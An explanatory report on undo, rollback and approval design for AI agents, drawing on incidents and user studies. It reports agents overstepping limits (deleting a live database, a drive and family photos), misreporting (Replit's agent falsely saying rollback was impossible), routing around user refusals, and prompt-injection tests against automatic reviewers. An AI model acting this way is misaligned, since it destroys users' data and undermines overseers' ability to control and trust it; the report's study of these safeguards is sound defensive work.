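The harness can record each action along with the action that would reverse it, instead of copying everything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if doing *a* and then some action *a*⁻¹ leaves the world unchanged. To undo a task, the harness runs the inverses from the latest action to the earliest. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works this way, STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken.

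The log has to include the old values. "Move to inbox" reverses "archive" only for messages that were in the inbox. If 40 of the newsletters came from a folder called "Recipes", the harness needs a record of that folder to put them back. Permanent deletion can be undone only if a copy exists. Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the new row.

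#### Compensating actions

When an action has no inverse, the harness has to use a compensating action instead. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach for databases in 1987. They split a long transaction into steps, called the sequence a saga, and gave each step a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, the second and the first, in that order. According to *POLAR*, a 2025 system called SagaLLM applies the same idea to agents and prepares the compensating actions when it plans the task.

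To cancel an airline ticket, the harness needs the booking reference, the cancellation terms, the deadline and permission to cancel. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The message corrects the recipient's information, but he may already have acted on the notification. The compensating action can also fail, for instance if the airline's website is down, and leave the task half undone.

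#### Delayed execution

The harness can also wait before acting. Email programs with an "undo send" button hold each message for a few seconds, so the button cancels a message that hasn't left yet. *Cordon* (2026) extends the idea to whole tasks. It makes local changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox, then checks the task as a whole before applying the changes and releasing the outbox.

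Holding an action briefly so the user can cancel it requires saving the prepared action in full. The hold doesn't help with mistakes that the user notices after it ends. A ten-second hold is useful to someone watching the screen but not to someone whose agent works overnight. A longer hold lets users catch more mistakes but delays every correct action, and a fare may sell out in the meantime.

Few published designs offer any of these methods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

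### One undo button, three results

Suppose an agent is planning a trip for a user and her sister. At 10:00 it edits their shared itinerary. At 10:01 it emails the hotel to say they will arrive at 9 p.m. At 10:02 it buys a $412 ticket with a $90 cancellation fee. At 10:05 the sister adds a restaurant to the itinerary. At 10:10 the user realizes that the agent chose the wrong week and presses undo. The table shows the results under three designs, the third of which holds the agent's work until 10:15.

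| | File snapshot only | Action log with compensating actions | Work held until 10:15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itinerary | Returns to the version before 10:00, without the sister's restaurant | Loses the agent's changes but keeps the restaurant | Keeps the restaurant; the agent's changes never reached it |
| Email to the hotel | Stays sent, with the wrong date | Stays sent; the hotel gets a correction | Never leaves |
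| Airline ticket | Stays booked | The airline cancels it and returns $322 | The agent never buys it |

The third design gives the best result, but only because the user noticed the mistake in time. At 10:20 the same button would do nothing unless the harness also had snapshots or compensating actions. Holding the steps also complicates the task because the hotel email gives an arrival time that depends on the flight, so the harness should release the purchase first and send the email only if the purchase succeeds.

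The first design is the most misleading if it reports "Changes undone", since the user may not learn about the ticket until the day of the flight. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that products should describe undo by its consequences, because reverting a file does not retract something already released. *Task-State Governance* proposes a dialog that previews which steps the system will restore and marks those it can't. For actions that can't be undone, this preview comes too late, because the user needs the warning before the agent acts.

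### Undoing one step among many

Word processors typically use linear undo, which removes the latest change, then the one before it. To correct the hotel email but keep the ticket, the user in the example would need selective undo, which reverses one chosen step and keeps the later ones. *Reflections on Undo* notes that selective undo matters most when several people share a document, because someone else may have edited the document between the mistake and the decision to undo it.

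James Archer, Richard Conway and Fred Schneider gave an influential account of undo in 1984. They treated a session as a script, a list of the commands the user has given so far. To undo a command, the user edits the script, and the system gives the result that running the edited script from the start would produce. For one person working on one document, that result is clear even when the deleted command is in the middle of the script.

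The correct result of an undo is less clear when other people have changed the same data. Suppose a user and her sister share a $100 budget. The agent adds $20, the sister then doubles the total to $240, and the user asks to undo the agent's step. Restoring the value saved before that step gives $100 and discards the sister's change. Subtracting the $20 gives $220. Replaying the changes without the agent's step gives $200. Each method works as designed, but none can show whether the sister wanted to double the budget or wanted it to be $240.

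Atul Prakash and Michael Knister described the general problem in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (1994). A shared system has to let people choose which step to undo based on who made it. Running the inverse of that step may fail if others have since changed the document. If two people's changes are interleaved in the same passage, undoing one person's may be impossible without undoing some of the other's. Alan Dix, a computer scientist who analyzed shared undo mathematically, writes on his website that "some nasty cases will always remain".

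The script approach is riskier for agents because their steps affect the outside world. Rerunning a list of text edits is harmless, but rerunning a list of tool calls could buy a second ticket. The model might also choose different actions the second time. A harness that uses scripts therefore has to identify which steps it can safely repeat.

Even "undo the last step" is ambiguous. *Dealing with Undo* discusses what should happen when someone types a word, scrolls down and then presses undo. Scrolling was the user's last action, but typing was the last action that changed the document. With an agent the difference is much larger, because the user's last action may have been one typed request, after which the agent made a hundred tool calls. One product's "Undo" button could reverse the last call, while another's could reverse the whole task.

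Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving Undo Attention*, argued that designers should treat undo as a user's intention that the system supports, not as a command. A user who wants their inbox restored doesn't care whether the harness restores a snapshot or moves each message back. On this view, an agent product needs to show what has changed and offer a way to reverse each change, even if no single command reverses them all.

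Dix's *Alas I am Undone* points out that people take more risks when they expect to be able to recover, which is dangerous if undo works inconsistently. This is an argument for making undo mean the same thing across agents. A user who has learned that one product's undo restores deleted files may let a second product delete files more freely, even though the second product's undo covers only the conversation.

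### Three losses and what came back

#### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. According to SaaStr, it lost 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work and that it had destroyed all versions of the database.

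Both statements were false. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* quotes him as writing that "despite Replit itself telling me rolling back wouldn't work here — it did". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means he started the rollback himself. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr attributes the wrong answer partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation. Lemkin nearly gave up on a working undo because the model had told him it wouldn't work. The harness has a record of its checkpoints, so it is a better source than the model for a list of recovery options.

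Replit then separated the development database from the live one and, by default, blocked the agent from accessing the live one. This makes a repeat less likely, but it also changed what rollback does. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live database. Someone who tries rollback today because it saved Lemkin's data would not get customer records back.

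To restore a Replit database to an earlier moment, the user has to open the database settings and choose a time within the recovery window, which is seven days by default. Replit lets users look at the old data before restoring it, which helps them pick the right time. After the restore, they can go back further but not forward again, so a user who picks the wrong time could lose good data.

#### The drive erased by Google's Antigravity

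In late 2025 a Greek photographer and graphic designer lost the contents of his D drive to Antigravity, Google's tool for building software with agents. He told The Register, which identified him as Tassos M., that he was not a developer and knew only a little about web code (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025). He wanted a program that would sort his photos by rating, and had turned on "Turbo mode", which lets the agent run commands without asking. The agent ran a command meant to clear the project's cache of temporary files, but the command targeted the whole drive.

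The command bypassed the Recycle Bin. A How-To Geek article archived by the AI Incident Database says recovery software couldn't salvage most of Tassos's media files, and Wang and colleagues also record that recovery largely failed. But Tassos had already backed up most of the lost files on another drive, according to The Register, so the damage was much smaller than "entire drive" suggests.

A reply on Cursor's user forum about a similar loss, *Disk D wipe out*, explains that Windows misread the quotation marks around a folder's name and shortened the path to the drive itself. An option in the command also turned off the usual confirmation. Recovery is unlikely on a solid-state drive, which may clear deleted data soon afterward, and more likely on an older hard disk. Even a partial recovery can be useless. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, a user on Google's forum reported getting back about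 500,000 files without their names and giving up. Another post there, *CRITICAL BUG*, describes Antigravity erasing a C drive in July 2026. Nobody appears to have checked these users' reports.

#### The photographs deleted by Claude Cowork

In February 2026, Claude Cowork deleted family photos taken by the wife of Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist. He had given the agent permission to delete temporary Office files, according to his posts, which are reproduced in NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent explained that its script had run a delete command on what it took to be a separate, empty folder.

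The photos weren't in the Trash because the command skipped it. Time Machine, Apple's backup program, didn't help either. Davidov called Apple, whose support staff pointed him to a feature of iCloud, its online storage service. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* says users can recover files deleted within the last 30 days. Davidov wrote that he was watching tens of thousands of files load, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records that he later reported recovering them.

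Wang and colleagues describe how the photos disappeared but not how Davidov got them back. He could recover them only because the folder had been in iCloud and he acted within a month. Nothing in his account suggests that Cowork itself offered a way to restore the files.

### Do users care more about stakes or reversibility?

Both drive owners and database owners discovered the limits of undo after the fact. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, July 2026) reports a study of how much control people wanted over different tasks. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech completed five tasks with OpenClaw and, after each one, rated it from 1 to 5 on several scales. The table shows the average ratings for success, trust and how much the students wanted the agent to ask before acting.

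| Task | Stakes | Reversible, according to the researchers? | Success | Trust | Wanted to be asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
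| Check an assignment before submission | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to be asked about the email far more than about the high-stakes assignment check, and all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without asking them. Pochampally and colleagues concluded that actions seemed to reduce trust when they were both irreversible and visible to other people, not simply when the stakes were high.

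The study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of other people seeing the result, because the email was the only task in which the agent did something that reached another person. The researchers classed the assignment check as irreversible too, yet it produced the lowest demand for approval, probably because the agent only identified the right file and submitted nothing, so the student could still check its answer. The study therefore shows that students distinguished advice from an action that reached someone else. The email also had the lowest success rating, which may explain part of the drop in trust.

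Every student did the tasks in the same order. Their version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview, so they were partly reacting to that design. The instructions also told them to have the email sent. One student acknowledged asking for this but still wanted a person to review the email first. This seems more like a wish for a final check than a complaint that the agent overreached.

The results provide little evidence about lay users, because all 20 students had used ChatGPT and had the technical skills to work with OpenClaw. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical people to be at least as cautious. That is plausible for sending an email, which most people know they can't take back, but less certain for a delete command that skips the Trash. Tassos and Davidov might both have been more careful if they had known that the usual way to undo a deletion wouldn't work.

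### What US law lets a person reverse

A user may have a legal right to cancel a purchase that the software can't undo. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Section 10 covers errors in electronic transactions, including those a person makes when dealing with another party's "electronic agent". The term means any automated program that acts without a person's review, which includes an ordinary online store.

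Suppose a shopper types 100 instead of 10 when ordering light bulbs, and the store's website takes the order without giving her a chance to correct it. She can cancel the order if she promptly tells the store that she made an error and didn't intend the purchase, takes reasonable steps to return the bulbs or follows the store's instructions for them, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The store can't remove this right in its terms of sale. The right doesn't apply if the website let her prevent or correct the error, for example on an order review page.

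The section does not clearly cover errors by the buyer's own AI agent. It refers to an error "made by the individual" in dealing with the electronic agent "of another person". When Operator bought the eggs, the journalist had made no error in dealing with the store. Even if a user mistypes a date when asking her own agent to book a flight, she has made the error in dealing with her agent, not with the airline's website.

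A lawyer could argue that the agent is only the user's tool, so its errors count as the user's own. But if the airline showed the agent a review page with the dates and price before payment, it arguably gave the buyer's side a chance to correct the error, even though no person saw the page. The journalist would also have had to tell the store promptly and not eat the eggs.

Where this right doesn't apply, section 10 defers to the contract and other law, including the law of mistake. Courts are usually reluctant to release someone from a contract over a one-sided mistake unless the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. UETA also recognizes contracts that automated programs make without human review, so the buyer can't get out of the contract simply by showing that she never saw the order. The EU's withdrawal function for online contracts, by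 contrast, doesn't require proof of an error.

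## How approval works and fails

When a user can neither undo a purchase nor legally cancel it, her only protection is to refuse it beforehand. An approval prompt gives her that chance if the harness shows it, the wording makes the purchase clear, and she reads the prompt before clicking.

### From tool call to answer

For a given permission mode and set of standing rules, the harness usually runs a tool call, blocks it or asks the user according to the kind of action. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. These triggers are predictable but crude. An agent uses the same tool to archive newsletters and a landlord's letters, so the user gets a prompt for both or for neither.

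The prompt then has to explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 31 of these, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, for instance because the user had turned prompts off. Some reports belong to both groups.

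Most prompts offer some version of "once", "always" and "no". "No" usually blocks only one tool call, which leaves the agent free to pursue the same goal another way. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex while fixing a program. Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. "No" also doesn't explain the user's reason. A user who refuses a $412 airline payment might think the fare is too high, dislike the airline or not want the agent to buy anything, and a single "Deny" button doesn't let her say which.

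#### How far "always" reaches

Answering "always" turns one decision into a standing rule. The word means different things in different products, so the user often has to guess how much the rule covers and how long it lasts.

Even experienced users write very broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands to run without an approval prompt. Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general-purpose programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

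In Auto mode, Claude Code suspends these broad rules so that its automatic reviewer can check the commands. The rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Someone who switches to Manual for closer control may therefore reactivate a rule she wrote months ago and has forgotten.

To revoke an "always" approval, the user has to find the rule and remove it, which affects only later actions. Researchers have paid little attention to this step. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers, and found only six that clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two systems learned rules from users' answers but gave users no way to prevent or reverse the learning. Commercial agents generally did better, with exceptions such as the Cowork folder access that users couldn't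 take back.

#### When nobody answers

An approval prompt that appears at 3 a.m. may get no reply for hours. The harness can wait, refuse the action or go ahead without approval. When an agent is booking a flight, waiting protects the user's money, but the fare may sell out. Refusing lets the agent try another action, which may be worse. Going ahead treats silence as consent, which is hard to justify for anything the user can't undo.

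Claude Code's automatic reviewer normally lets the agent try another approach after blocking an action, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the agent is running with no way to ask anyone, the harness ends the process instead. This prevents an unapproved action but can leave a task half finished. A travel-booking agent built this way might book the hotel and then shut down before buying the flight.

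### Why people stop reading prompts

Habituation means paying less attention to a prompt the more often it appears. Suppose one agent request in 200 is harmful. A user who reads every request carefully will find nothing wrong with 199 of them, and would have got the same result faster by clicking "Allow" on those without reading. She gradually learns to skip the reading, and does the same when the harmful request arrives.

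Studies of older software show that people often overlook or misunderstand permission requests. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only about 17 percent of the Android users they studied paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Just 3 percent of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Neither figure measures how attention declines over time.

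Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell tested whether habits carry over from one program to another. In a 2010 field experiment with more than 80,000 users of a privacy tool, they varied the look and wording of a consent dialog. People accepted more readily when it resembled a software license agreement, which they had clicked through many times before. Users may therefore already be in the habit of approving when they see their first agent prompt.

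People don't ignore every warning, however. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings and found that users clicked through fewer than a quarter of those about malicious websites. For warnings about insecure connections, the click-through rate was 70 percent in Chrome and 33 percent in Firefox. The two browsers had different users as well as different designs, but the gap suggests that presentation matters.

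#### An experiment with dangerous commands

The most direct evidence on agents comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

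Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with habituation. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, so the low overall rate may exaggerate how careless people are with their own computers. Anthropic used the result to justify replacing prompts with automatic review.

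### How often developers approve and interrupt

In ordinary use, people approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic put the share at 93 percent in March 2026 and at 97 percent in an August article. Most of these requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. They evidently do evaluate a proposal when it is large enough to be worth reading and they can judge whether it matches what they want.

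Users also check fewer actions in advance and interrupt more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 percent of work steps. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

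Interrupting an agent can take knowledge that a lay user may not have. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, which a lay user could notice more easily.

Claude Code's users are not all programmers, but they don't represent the general public well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model was able to infer the user's occupation in about 70 percent of them. Software and related jobs formed the largest group, followed by business and finance, while management, sales and legal jobs were growing fastest among the rest. The average user spent 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic hasn't broken down approval or interruption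 rates by occupation, so the 97 percent could be higher or lower for people without a technical background.

### An experiment with people outside the software industry

If people approve too readily, two alternatives are to let an automatic reviewer handle routine actions or to have users make rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared both with ordinary approval prompts. In August 2026, Yan recruited US adults through UserTesting, a paid testing service, and excluded anyone who worked in the software industry. After other exclusions that Yan had set in advance, 113 people remained.

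Each participant supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day of email, an airport trip and travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, posting publicly that the user was traveling, and reading her bank transactions and her private messages. Each prompt described the action in the same plain language in every design.

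One group got a prompt for all 18 actions. The second had automated review, in which an AI model had judged each action before the study began. The model let eight run and sent ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. The third group first chose a standing rule (do it automatically, ask first or never do it) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

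| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Users' own standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less than the group with a prompt for everything (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Its 14.5-point gap with the automated review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over a single day. All three groups completed most of the required actions.

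#### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules (81 percent) to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to automatic permission. Under most of the rules, the user therefore still had to make the decision when prompted.

The 35 participants faced seven overreach actions each, 245 in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and 15 ran automatically. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them (67 percent). The approval rate for the same seven actions was 40 percent in the group prompted for everything and 46 percent in the group with automated review.

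Selection explains some of that difference. The most cautious people chose "never" and saw no prompt, so those who did answer prompts were a more permissive group. But selection can't explain the gap in overall blocking, because that figure already includes the rules' 31 automatic blocks. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed that anything still reaching them had passed some check. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons.

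Participants may also have wanted some of the actions they approved. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport, and many may have been glad of the help. Excluding that action lowers the approval rates to 32, 40 and 61 percent but leaves their order unchanged. Before the task, Yan had asked participants about similar actions, and their answers make the approvals more troubling. In the rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said an assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them.

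Broad categories made it harder to choose a firm rule. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass but also the airport ride. But 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for private information, where both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful, so the breadth of the category doesn't explain that choice. Participants couldn't know in advance what would come up, so keeping the decision open was reasonable, even though it gave them little protection later.

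All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so feeling in control is weak evidence that a design protects the user.

#### Limits of the experiment

Yan's participants had no real money or private data at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. They might have been stricter with their own bank accounts, or less attentive after a month of prompts. Yan, the study's sole author, also designed the scenario that defines which actions count as overreach.

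Yan assigned the first participants at random but then recruited more people only for the rules group, to bring it closer in size to the others. In the original random sample, which had just 16 people in the rules group, the gap with the every-action group was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the extra recruits don't account for the result. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which feature of the rules made people approve more.

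It also shows little about how well automatic reviewers work. Yan's reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, so the 54 percent measures how often people refused an action after being correctly warned about it. They refused no more often with 10 prompts than with 18. Reducing the number of prompts may not by itself make people more careful, although 18 may be too few for habituation to set in.

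Standing rules are also hard to apply in real products because the harness must identify which tools spend, send or delete. Yan had an AI model classify 120 tools from their names and descriptions, then used the results to simulate "never" rules. The rules missed 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others.

### What automatic reviewers catch and miss

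Unlike Yan's scripted reviewer, real reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code is a separate AI model that checks tool calls before the harness runs them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve a call. A quick first check flags suspicious calls, which the model then reasons about at more length. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

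The reviewer's main benefit is fewer interruptions. A user can leave such an agent working for hours without returning to find it waiting for permission to read a web page. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, it blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, while the first check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent.

The reviewer also let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee asked for. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

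In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. A lay user would face the same error if the reviewer treated "tidy my inbox" as consent to delete mail permanently. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

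#### Compared with human approval

Whether 17 percent is acceptable depends on how carefully the user would otherwise check. Anthropic wrote when it introduced the reviewer in March 2026 that the reviewer was not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. In the later experiment with paid testers, the reviewer blocked 89 percent of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6 percent. People refused only six of the commands that the reviewer allowed, and the other 110 got past both. Also asking for approval from someone who approves out of habit would therefore have caught very little more.

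Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those reviewed automatically. But flagged sessions are not typical, and users chose their own modes, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

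Reviewers from different companies may not protect users equally. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, tested agents by planting hidden instructions in material they would read. With Anthropic's reviewer, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded. With Codex's reviewer, 5.8 percent of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. Most of this gap probably comes from the models, because without a reviewer, fewer than 0.1 percent of attempts succeeded on the Claude models, compared with 19 percent on OpenAI's. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

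#### What the user doesn't see

An automatic reviewer removes prompts, so the user no longer sees what the agent is trying to do, as with the email draft that the Claude chatbot created without asking. The user may not see blocked actions either. If the reviewer stops an agent from publishing a private report and the agent finds another way to share it, the user may never learn about the first attempt. She would probably want to know, since it might change how much she trusts the agent with the next task.

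Automatic review is becoming the default on Anthropic's team plans as well as its individual ones, but the company says its published data apply only to Claude Code. Many lay users will so rely on a reviewer whose published error rates come from programming work. A coding agent's file edits are often easy to undo because programmers keep old versions, but an email to a landlord is hard to undo once sent.

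### Prompts that show the consequence

Some actions will still need a person's decision, and a better prompt might help her make it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied harm that builds up over several steps in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

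The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions, making 960 decisions in all. The first interface showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect. In the auditor example, it showed that the attachment came from the raw invoice records and that approving the request would send it to the auditor.

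| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of organizing that information. After adjustment, the consequence prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The design may well help, but 20 people per interface were too few to show that it does. Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

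The benefit also depended on the type of violation. When the request itself was visibly wrong, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, people approved 7 of 40 requests with the consequence prompt and 10 of 40 with the log. When they had to connect the request to earlier steps, they approved 22 of 80 with the prompt and 29 of 80 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either interface. A one-sentence summary apparently left out too much of the chain for people to follow it.

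Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would keep people alert. If only one request in several hundred were unsafe, they would probably read less carefully. The consequence prompt also took about 17 seconds longer than a short description, which adds up to about 28 minutes over a hundred prompts. The consequence prompt therefore makes more sense for a few important decisions than for every tool call.

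#### Finding the consequence automatically

The volunteers saw consequence statements that the researchers knew to be correct, but a real product would have to work out the consequences itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which sources and compares each action with the user's instructions. It caught 107 of 120 violations: 38 of the 40 visible in the request and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions.

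The researchers also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small AI models, the agent carried out a violation in 13 of 240 runs, down from 110, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 214 to 206. Much of this protection therefore required no human attention, but it did require a complete record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Blocking every uncertain case then reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77 percent. The record could easily have such gaps when an agent works across a mail company, a bank and an airline.

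The design also ties an approval to the exact action shown on the screen and checks again if anything changes. If a user approves a $412 ticket and the price rises to $530 before the agent pays, her approval no longer applies. This check would be useful with any kind of prompt, especially one left unanswered overnight.

### What people want to know before approving

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Their answers suggest what a permission prompt should make easy to find.

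- **Whether the action changes anything.** Nearly all, 98 percent, were more willing to approve read-only access, and 77 percent checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges.
- **How far it reaches.** Clear limits on access made 81 percent more willing to approve.
- **Whether it fits the task.** Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't match what they had asked for.
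- **Whether they could recover from it.** Deletion made 69 percent less willing to approve, and one interviewee relied on backups to make mistakes recoverable.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can reverse an action and how, with stronger warnings for actions the user can't reverse. Such prompts would have helped the people who lost files because a delete command skipped the Trash. They also warn companies against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, so a system that learned from their approvals could create standing rules based on fatigue rather than preference.

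The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully. That is hard to reconcile with how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, though the two groups were different people. Once the agent had acted, 58 percent wanted a lasting record of what it did, and 56 percent wanted finer control over what it could access.

Lay users can't simply copy the practitioners' habits. About a third of respondents checked the name of the file an agent wanted to use, and a quarter focused on the command or title, which may mean little to someone without technical training. Also, 59 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. But a person who asks an agent to tidy her inbox has already granted that access, so the approval prompts need to show which emails it is about to delete and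 whether she can recover them.

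## What a standard could fix, and the case for and against

A standard could require every agent to tell users whether they can recover what it is about to delete. It could also specify the prompt's wording, layout or button order. These are separate decisions, because two products can show the same stop icon but do different things when a user clicks it.

### Five levels of uniformity

A standard could make five aspects of a control uniform: the behavior it guarantees, its words and icons, its place and gesture, the messages that software components exchange when someone uses it, and the report the user gets afterwards. The table gives an example of each.

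| Level | Stop | Undo | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed behavior | No new tool calls after a set time, including from helper agents | Other people's later changes survive | Nothing runs until the user answers |
| Words and icons | "Stop" never means "pause" | "Undo" never means "send a correction" | "Allow once" covers a single action |
| Place and gesture | One press, in the same corner of every screen | A button beside each action in the history | "Allow" and "Deny" always in the same order |
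| Messages between components | The tool confirms whether it stopped | The tool states whether its action is reversible | The tool states what kind of harm it could do |
| Report afterwards | What finished, what didn't and what is uncertain | What came back and what didn't | Who or what approved the action, and for how long |

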